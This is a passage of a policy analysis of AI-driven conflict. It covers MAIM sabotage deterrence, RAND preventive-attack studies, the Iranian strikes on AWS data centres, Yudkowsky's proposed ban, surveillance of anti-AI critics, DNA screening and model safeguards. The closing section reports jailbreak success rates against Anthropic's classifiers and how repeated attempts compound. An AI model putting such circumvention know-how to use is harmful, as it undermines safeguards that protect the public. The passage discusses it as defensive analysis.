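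There are good reasons to doubt that the advantage would be decisive. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and weapons at a cost that compared well with other methods, and would sometimes fail. For example, even a very well-designed missile shield would still need factories, radars and tests. However, Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no single weapon matters as much as the speed at which a country with vastly better AI could keep producing new ones.

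Recent experience also makes a lasting lead look less likely. The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. But R1 also surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations, which makes a sudden breakthrough look harder to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja think a small lead could become a large one through *intelligence recursion*, in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, though one of their critics thinks it could be days or weeks.

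The nuclear premise is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, about as many as China had in 2025. If a rival's AI-guided attack destroyed 95 percent of them and its defences stopped 90 percent of the rest, the number that got through would be

600 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 3.

Three warheads could destroy three cities. The attacker would also have to trust, without a full rehearsal, that everything would work the first time. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which takes a series of demanding technical achievements. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, presents differing views on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more actors.

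Leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief could start a war as easily as a true one. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power, even though a private company built it. The Chinese government might therefore see a threat in an AI laboratory that the US government barely controls.

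### RAND's estimate

The most systematic study of the question is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Burdette and Demelash built a framework of the pressures that lead to preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

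The second finding reverses the usual picture, in which a frightened country attacks the one ahead of it. A plausible explanation is that the country with AGI would already know how valuable it was and might have the weapons to attack safely, whereas the country without it would have to attack a stronger opponent. If so, the danger of an attack would continue after one country had developed AGI.

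A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025), RAND's four main variables are the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three are close to the terms in Powell's condition for war. Leaders might attack, or "roll the iron dice" in RAND's phrase, if they expected to lose power irreversibly to enemies bent on destroying them and thought they could prevent that loss without a general war.

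Clark warns that advisers who convince government leaders that AGI will transform the world may also make an attack more likely. That risk is real, but leaders who take AI seriously have other options, including talks with rivals. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

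*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. The paper, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

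MAIM has a ladder of actions that a government could take against a rival close to superintelligence:

1. Spies and hackers find out how far the project has got.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil the work, for example by degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a model.
3. If that fails, the government openly launches cyberattacks on the data centres or the power stations that supply them.
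4. As a last resort, it bombs the data centres or their power supply.

The threat is supposed to deter because nobody wants to spend billions on a project that a rival will wreck. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are easy to hit. The hardware sits in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Defending these targets would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on AI.

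Under MAD, a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas a government following MAIM acts before its rival finishes building the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore deny that MAIM needs the conditions that made MAD work, such as forces that can survive a first strike. They compare MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The original paper also recommends ways to keep the stand-off from turning into a war. Governments would say in advance what they would do at each stage, put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. In time, inspections could replace much of the spying and sabotage.

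Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. It is both, and the forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the argument into three claims and two conclusions.

### Whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone

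*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, argues that a country facing the threat may have little to lose by going ahead with its AI programme. It loses the programme if it gives in, and also if it ignores the threat and its rival carries it out.

Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Let *V* be the value of reaching superintelligence first, *c* the cost of the project and *s* the chance that it survives sabotage. Going ahead is worthwhile when

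*sV* > *c*.

If winning is worth 100 times the cost of the project, the country gains on average by trying whenever its chance of escaping sabotage is above 1 percent. So the decisive advantage that is supposed to make sabotage necessary also makes the threat of sabotage less effective. A government could restore the deterrent by threatening something worse than the loss of the project, but that would be a threat of war.

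Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even against a country determined to go ahead. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less alarming methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to buy time, but it is weaker than the claim that nobody would race.

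Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misread each other's progress in AI. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but DeepSeek's success came partly from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying to monitor progress can look like an attempt to steal the technology, and a country trying to avoid sabotage has a strong incentive to spread false information.

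Suppose a country has 50 large AI projects, one of which is close to superintelligence. If a spy agency correctly identifies a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10 percent of the time, it will flag about five harmless projects and probably the dangerous one. If a state attacked every flagged project, about five in six attacks would hit the wrong target. An agency that required more proof would make fewer of these mistakes but might miss the dangerous project.

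Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is near, and so concludes that it should attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the risk of war, but say it would do so in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but governments that followed it would regard sabotage as legitimate and prepare for it, which could make them quicker to act on a false alarm.

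**Red lines.** Wildeford and Delaney say that AI has no clear threshold comparable to launching a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the work of AI research, as a threshold and argue that a threshold needn't be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive. But an attack on a power grid would be easier to recognize, because it has obvious victims. Developers already use AI to help with AI research, so a government would have to work out when AI had begun doing all of it, probably without inside access to the developer.

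**Dispersed computing.** Fifty smaller data centres would be much harder to disable at once than a single enormous one. RAND's study of preventive attack recommends spreading out and protecting data centres, because a state would be less tempted to launch an attack that won't work. RAND researchers expanded on the idea in April 2026 with AGI Rideout, a strategy to make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare the country to withstand a rival's new weapons.

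RAND argues that a vulnerable data centre invites attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, argue that a heavily protected one looks like a bid for dominance and may frighten rivals into attacking while they still can. RAND's advice seems safer once data centres are well protected. While they are being strengthened, though, a rival may see a last chance to attack, as Israel did before Iraq's reactor started up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to defend themselves against hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles would remain to deter them, which would be dangerously unstable.

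Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rational states would escalate even without cooperation, and that an agreed escalation ladder makes this less chaotic. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. Later events have weakened their comparison with Iran. They made it in September 2025, after the American and Israeli bombing that June, and within six months the same countries were at war again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the two leading AI powers.

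In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats. Patell and Guest examine what that would require of the United States. They argue that a public promise not to threaten other countries' survival would help only if the United States would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from dominance, and that a future president might not share the intentions of the one who made it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one or whether it would abuse it, because reassurance then only has to reduce the rival's fear.

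### What people recommend in exercises

RAND has also run crisis simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise named Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the American president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

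Many participants wanted to help American developers with investment, looser energy rules or access to government data. Those who thought the first to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, and were more willing to consider options that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AGI's threats to humanity were prepared to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

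This modestly supports RAND's theory that beliefs about a lasting advantage matter. Six meetings are a small sample, and people who favour a tough policy may say that AGI is decisive to justify that policy. An imaginary crisis also carries no risk of death. The most useful result may be that fear of China's AI pushed people towards confrontation, while fear of AI itself pushed them towards cooperation.

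In an August 2026 report, Stokes recommends that the US government run an exercise on keeping China from reaching AGI, to work out at what point America might step in and by what means. He wants officials to consider options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI. At an online event the following week, he said agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea of bombing data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

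Stokes was asking for a study, and armed forces routinely study wars they hope never to fight. He also acknowledges the risk of a general war and doubts that AGI would guarantee dominance. Still, a former White House official has now publicly discussed bombing a nuclear power's AI industry as a policy option. N2, the premise that a government judges force better than waiting, is therefore no longer discussed only by people far from power.

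### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Amazon said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck", according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three clusters of data centres in Amazon's Emirates region went offline. It also cites the Uptime Institute, which monitors the industry, as judging this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

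*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages disrupted banking, payments, and services such as ride-hailing and food delivery. The outages showed that a country doesn't need an advanced air force to take computing offline.

But Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building advanced AI. The attack was part of a barrage of drones and missiles against Gulf states, fired in response to the American and Israeli strikes that had killed Ali Khamenei the day before, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports that the Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. That stated reason doesn't explain the attacks on the two sites in the Emirates, which did more damage.

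AI may have been part of what made Amazon a target. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but the military hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. But Iran was attacking a tool that an enemy was using in a war already under way, as armies attack fuel depots. Khamenei had wanted Iran to master AI. The strikes are therefore almost no evidence that a state would start a war to prevent AGI, though they are good evidence that data centres have become military targets.

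The attacks also provide little evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on its most important laboratory, because the buildings belonged to an American company but stood in other countries, and America was already bombing Iran.

### Yudkowsky's case for enforcing a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". If they are right, a government gains nothing by building it first, and a foreign data centre used to build it threatens people in every country, including its own.

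He set out the policy in a March 2023 article for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for an international ban on large AI training runs, with limits on computing power that would apply to everyone, "including governments and militaries". Governments would track every advanced chip sold. He wrote that members of the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it were building a forbidden cluster of chips. Nuclear-armed members should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. He also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange".

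Yudkowsky meant that governments should carry out the airstrike even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He denied some readers' conclusion that he wanted to drop nuclear bombs on data centres. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly propose that the other powers first explain that the data centre frightens them and ask the country to stop. If it refuses, the powers should destroy the data centre with sabotage, cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

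The clarification matters morally, since bombing a building is very different from starting a nuclear war. It matters less for estimating the risk, because Yudkowsky's policy requires governments to act even against a country that has threatened nuclear retaliation and might not be bluffing.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objects that he asks people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own policy could cause. The force of this objection depends on how likely the hypothetical danger is. Suppose a strike carries a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people. The expected loss is 500 million lives. Counting only people alive today, the strike breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

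500 million ÷ 8 billion = 6.25 percentage points.

Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain without a ban, so a strike that preserved the ban would easily pass this test. Someone who thought the data centre had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone could not justify the strike, even if it was sure to work. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, and less about war.

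Yudkowsky's policy has a practical weakness even if he is right about AI. Destroying one building helps only if the ban survives, and a nuclear war would probably end the cooperation the ban depends on. Clark, who is more optimistic about AI and found the book helpful, asks how anyone would police research whose main equipment is computers, which are sold all over the world. The ban would be less likely to last if it needed frequent airstrikes.

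A universal ban has one advantage over MAIM in that countries obeying it don't fall behind their rivals, who must stop too. That removes much of the reason for a preventive war, provided the countries enforcing the ban can prove that they have also stopped. If America bombed a Chinese data centre while its own companies went on training larger models, China would reasonably conclude that America was seeking dominance.

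Yudkowsky answers the charge that he encourages violence by distinguishing government force from private violence, much as people ordinarily distinguish police from vigilantes. He says that only governments should use force, under an agreement that other countries know about in advance, and that those countries can avoid the force by complying.

### From sabotage to a nuclear weapon

A conflict over AI could stop at many points before anyone used a nuclear weapon, and similar conflicts have stopped at most of them.

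| Step | How the conflict could end there |
|---|---|
| One government secretly spoils a rival's training run | The rival blames a technical fault, or keeps quiet, as Syria did after Israel bombed its reactor |
| It openly attacks data centres or power supplies with computer code | The rival responds with its own cyberattack, or the two negotiate |
| It bombs the data centres | The rival limits its response to similar targets, or decides the project isn't worth a war |
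| Their armed forces fight | They agree a ceasefire, as India and Pakistan did in May 2025 |
| A leader considers using a nuclear weapon | The leader accepts a loss because the other side could retaliate |

A conflict seems most likely to stop at the early steps. Stuxnet wrecked Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, and a government that damages a rival's computers covertly makes it easier for the rival not to respond. Bombing a nuclear power's territory is a far larger step. India and Pakistan have bombed each other's territory without either using nuclear weapons, but neither was trying to prevent the other from gaining permanent dominance.

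A leader who believed that a rival's AI would soon be able to find every submarine and missile launcher might put nuclear forces on high alert, or authorize commanders to fire without further orders, before any bombing had begun. A false warning would then be much more dangerous. Patell and Guest note that a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to the state's survival.

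Armed forces also use commercial data centres, so an attack meant to stop AI research could disable military intelligence or communications systems. The state attacked might mistake this for the start of a much larger attack, especially during a crisis over Taiwan or Ukraine.

Specialists disagree widely about the overall risk. Patell and Guest place the MAIM paper at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and RAND's Burdette at the low end. Burdette's view looks more convincing for now, because attacking a nuclear power is obviously and immediately dangerous, while the advantage an attack would prevent remains uncertain. The balance would change if a government became convinced that its deterrent was about to fail.

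A deliberate biological attack is a much less plausible result of a conflict between states over AI. None of the main proposals and studies described here predicts that a state would release a disease to stop a rival's AI programme. RAND's work on biological danger concerns other routes. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises on the misuse of AI to create new biological threats, with 119 participants, including senior officials. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

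A disease would serve a state that wanted to stop AI no better than it would serve a terrorist with the same aim. It would also work more slowly than a missile and would probably spread to the state's own population. A government that wanted to kill a few leading researchers might conceivably use a toxin, such as the ricin an assassin used to kill the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in London in 1978. Such an assassination would technically involve a biological weapon, but it would not start an epidemic.

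## What governments and companies do about the risk

Governments and companies mostly try to reduce grievance (G1), the turn to violence (G2), access to weapons (G4) and a government's reasons for attacking a rival (N2). Hardly any policy addresses the wish for mass death or collapse (G3), because officials seldom learn of it before someone acts. The measures can also work against each other. For example, police who watch a peaceful campaign to catch a few violent members may convince the rest that protest is pointless.

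### Giving people a say

Many residents oppose local data centres, and governments can grant what they want. Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans, including 63 percent of Republicans, opposed having a data centre in their area. According to Tech Policy Press, fourteen states were considering moratoriums on data centres in June 2026. New York announced one soon afterwards.

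A moratorium halts construction while officials study a project's effects on water and the environment. Veilleux-Lepage told The National that pausing to publish such studies "helps to narrow the accountability gap", his term for harm that no identifiable person decided on. The Counter Extremism Project also recommends that developers disclose how much energy and water they will need, and that residents get a real consultation and a way to appeal.

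Workers have gained some protection through contracts and law. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in 2025 that restricts full automation of the ports. An EU directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and entitles the worker to an explanation. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive covers people such as couriers and drivers, but it doesn't protect translators whose clients have switched to a chatbot.

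Nobody has shown that any of these measures prevents violence, and doing so would be hard. If a country had two attacks a year and a reform halved the rate, researchers would need at least six years to distinguish the improvement from chance. The case for redress therefore depends on history, and on the fact that people with a legitimate complaint deserve an answer whether or not any of them is dangerous.

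Redress also has the least effect on the people most relevant to G3. A moratorium wouldn't have satisfied Kaczynski, who wanted the whole system gone, or Schwander, who wanted most people dead. It might prevent some arson without changing the number of people who want to release a plague.

### Whether concessions reward violence

The usual objection to redress is that giving way after an attack encourages others to attack. Some evidence supports this. The Swing rioters delayed threshing machines, and ETA could claim a victory at Lemóniz. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the Swing Riots became more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The political scientist Robert Pape examined 11 suicide-bombing campaigns between 1980 and 2001 and concluded that six won at least some concessions.

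But Max Abrahms studied 28 terrorist groups with a total of 42 policy objectives and found that they achieved those objectives only about 7 percent of the time. He and Pape measured different things, since a partial troop withdrawal can count as a concession without giving a group what it wants. Violent groups seem to win some concessions fairly often but rarely achieve their full aims. That is more discouraging for someone who wants to end AI development everywhere than for someone who wants to block a single building.

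The opposing claim is that giving opponents a way to be heard prevents violence. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) relies on Dieter Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements, which found that governments avoided the worst escalation when they talked to opponents early and made regulatory concessions, while opponents became more radical when governments dismissed or repressed them. At Creys-Malville in 1977, French police killed one protester and wounded more than 100 others. Less than five years later, Nissim and his accomplices fired rockets at the same site.

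That sequence is suggestive, but it may only show that governments find it easier to talk to movements that are already moderate. The Luddite case is similarly hard to interpret. Frame-breaking in Nottinghamshire died down in early 1812 while the knitters petitioned Parliament for protection. The Commons passed a bill, the Lords rejected it, and machine-breaking later returned. The timing fits the idea that violence falls when people have a legal way to seek change, but the government had also filled the county with troops, which could explain the lull. Veilleux-Lepage says only that the historical record "suggests, though it does not prove" that violence over mechanisation receded where regulation and welfare arrived.

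Governments can largely avoid rewarding attackers while still letting people change policy peacefully. The Indianapolis council would have rewarded the gunman if it had cancelled its data centre the morning after the shooting, but rejecting the project after hearings, on evidence from residents, would reward the residents. Outsiders can't always tell the difference, so governments should set their procedures before any attack and keep to the timetable afterwards. A government that refuses a sensible reform because a gunman also wants it is still letting him decide policy.

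### The "anti-technology" label

American police and intelligence agencies have begun to treat hostility to technology as a category of threat. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Its report, *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* (May 2026), describes a New York police assessment that AI could, within five years, fuel protests that turn into "anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED did not find that term in any public FBI or Homeland Security guide to extremism.

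The label covers very different people. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, the documents concern both the Zizians, whom prosecutors have linked to several killings, and town halls and budget meetings where residents complain about data centres. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

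In December 2025, analysts at the fusion centre inside Philadelphia's police department wrote in a bulletin that extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. They had "medium confidence" in the threat to the region and said they had no specific information about any plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) reports that some of the posts the analysts collected discussed burning data centres or visiting them with explosives. Those posts seem worth police attention. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that the analysts also included a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*, and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk.

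The agencies defend their assessments by saying they need early warning. A Philadelphia police spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and don't characterise lawful speech as criminal. The argument has some merit, because a lone attacker belongs to no organisation that police could infiltrate, so public posts may be the only clue. Abrams argues in GNET that researchers need to follow anti-technology content on social media because it can draw people towards violence or into other extremist groups.

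The agencies' best recent example is probably a plot to attack a martial-arts event at the White House with explosive drones, which the FBI says it disrupted in June 2026. The National reports that the Justice Department listed opposition to data centres among the motives. Tech Policy Press describes a weaker link. According to an affidavit, one suspect had been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centres using up local water. Neither account shows that monitoring critics of AI helped to uncover the plot.

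Civil-liberties lawyers and several researchers who warn about anti-technology violence object to surveillance of lawful critics. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil-rights lawyer, called the bulletin an effort to "demonize community opposition". Sledge and Biddle recall that Pennsylvania's governor apologised in 2010 after the state's homeland-security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. Veilleux-Lepage argues that using the threat of violence to justify surveillance of AI-safety communities, labour organisers or environmentalists would produce "further radicalization", because people who already think lawful channels have closed would see the surveillance as proof. At the event The National covered, Lubrano also cautioned against equating organised opposition with extremism, and said people harmed by progress have every right to help shape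 it.

This is a prediction, and so far nobody has linked an anti-AI attack to surveillance of critics. But the monitoring would be a bad idea even if it didn't make things worse, because police who collect opinions about data centres have to sift through most of the population. The Counter Extremism Project suggests looking instead for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action. By that standard, Moreno-Gama's alleged talk of "Luigi'ing" executives would have justified a closer look, but not his fear of extinction. Although Abrams is interested in online narratives, she too wants intelligence work limited to signs of violent intent.

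### The American counterterrorism strategy

The White House published a 16-page counterterrorism strategy on 6 May 2026. *Trump Administration Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (Beck, 2026) lists the strategy's three main targets as drug cartels and gangs, established Islamist groups, and violent left-wing extremists, including anarchists. Sebastian Gorka, the president's counterterrorism director, said the plan was to identify each group's networks, cut off its weapons, money and recruits, and then dismantle its capacity to operate. In the strategy, the administration promises not to turn these powers on Americans who "simply disagree" with it.

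The strategy would work better against organisations than against the attackers in recent cases, who mostly had no recruits or funding to cut off. It is also one-sided. The terrorism researcher Jacob Ware, quoted by ProPublica, noted that it doesn't mention far-right extremism at all. Army Times' *White House casts cartels, jihadists and left-wing extremists as significant* (2026) cites CSIS figures from 2024 that attribute 112 deaths over a decade to right-wing attackers and 13 to left-wing ones, although Gorka claimed that the left had carried out more political assassinations and attempts than the right in recent years. An agent who followed the strategy closely would look for the anarchists among Lubrano's three milieus and could miss the eco-fascists, who have killed far more people.

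The strategy ranks terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction as the most dangerous terrorist threat, and The Jerusalem Post reports a promise to maintain and increase the resources devoted to preventing it. Those resources may fall short. *Failure to Protect* (2026), from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, accuses the administration of cancelling critical funding and firing or reassigning essential national-security staff. The report is hostile to the administration, but having fewer staff would make it harder to keep a promise to stop more plots.

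President Trump has made the pledge about disagreement less believable. On 14 September he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and told "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. Two days later the Justice Department reminded the public that anyone who demonstrates as an agent of a foreign power must register or face up to five years in prison. The department named nobody, didn't mention AI and affirmed the right to free expression. According to Raw Story, the journalist Ken Klippenstein connected the warning to Trump's posts and argued that the real targets were ordinary Americans. That connection is an inference, but someone who reads both statements in one week could reasonably decide to stay away from a protest.

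### Guards, and Anthropic's watch on activists

Companies have responded to threats mainly by protecting their own people. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee on 15 April and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. San Francisco police have dealt with several other threats to Anthropic or OpenAI employees.

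Guards and locked doors protect only the people and sites that have them. As executives and company sites become harder to reach, Veilleux-Lepage expects the risk to shift to researchers on open campuses and to the substations that supply the sites. A company that counts only attacks on its headquarters would mistake that shift for a drop in the overall risk.

In September 2026, the journalist Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists and taking a "pre-crime" approach to threats. His evidence includes a job listing for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats including terrorism, crime and activism. An Anthropic listing from a few months earlier also included activism. Boguslaw also found a podcast in which an Anthropic security manager said that a contractor, Samdesk,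 had given about 60 minutes' warning that a protest would start early, and that staff took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance.

Anthropic didn't respond to Boguslaw. In July, it had told the *Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The newspaper reported that Anthropic was tracking several people involved in incidents the company had reported to police. Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Specialist* listing says the security team exists to reduce physical risks in a way that protects the company's "people, assets, operations, and reputation".

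The evidence supports part of Boguslaw's account. Anthropic's own staff say it monitors protests, and the company has reported people to the police before any crime. But "pre-crime" is Boguslaw's term. The closest phrase from the company is its security manager's stated goal of "predictive and preventative threat engagement", and avoiding a crowd is ordinary work for a bodyguard. The evidence doesn't show whether the list of persons of interest includes any peaceful campaigners. The most worrying detail is the word "reputation", because a lawful critic can damage a company's reputation without threatening anybody.

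AI companies face hard decisions about when to report users to police. Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user had written to its chatbot, Claude, about buying a rifle and having the chief executive "in his sights", but refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. The man said he had been joking, and police didn't arrest him. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who had some sympathy for the company because it could be liable if it said nothing and a crime followed. He also expected that as AI companies become more hated, they will face more pressure to report people whom police shouldn't be pursuing. Companies that report users should at least give police enough information to judge the threat.

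Companies and governments may come to work more closely on security. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports a campaign to have the US government designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals, which would let companies and federal agencies share more information. His sources fear that the main effect would be more surveillance of critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI regulation, published the case for designation in August, arguing that other vital services now depend on AI. Britain gave data centres a similar status in 2024. The designation could help protect a power supply, but the rules would need to prevent anyone from using it to collect the names of people at a planning meeting.

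### Screening DNA orders

Governments can make biological weapons harder to get without changing anyone's motives. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In *synthesis screening*, a company's software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous germs and toxins. If an order matches, a specialist checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009.

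Screening of DNA orders has obvious gaps. In a test published in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with the FBI's approval, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. AI also creates new gaps. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI programs could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Screening can therefore be improved, but an attacker needs only one supplier whose screening is still weak.

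Official rules leave much of this to the suppliers:

| | Holding dangerous germs | Selling synthetic DNA | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Laboratories must register, and the FBI vets people with access | A 2024 federal framework works through research funding; a May 2025 order told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed | California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks |
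| European Union | Mostly national law, with EU rules on worker safety and exports | The Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 | The AI Act makes providers of the most powerful models assess and reduce systemic risks; the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | A 2001 anti-terrorism act makes laboratories notify the government and lets police demand better security | Voluntary guidance from October 2024 | The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with developers |

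The American framework applies to a university with a federal grant but not to a private buyer without federal funding. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It requires developers to disclose their plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't set a level of danger at which they must stop. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to curb state AI laws, though it can't repeal a statute.

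Nuclear material has had binding rules for longer. Since 2016, an amended convention has required its members to protect civilian material at home as well as in transit, but no inspectors check whether they comply.

### Safeguards on AI models

AI developers try to stop their models from helping with weapons by training them to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run a *classifier*, a separate program that blocks questions and answers that look dangerous. Staff investigate suspicious accounts and can close them. Axios' *Help wanted* (July 2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including analysts of nuclear and chemical threats.

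In early 2025, Anthropic published a test in which classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick one of its models into giving forbidden answers from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would still have about an 89 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.956⁵⁰). The classifiers are therefore much more useful when staff notice the first few failed attempts and close the account. An attacker who did get a forbidden answer would still have to produce a weapon.

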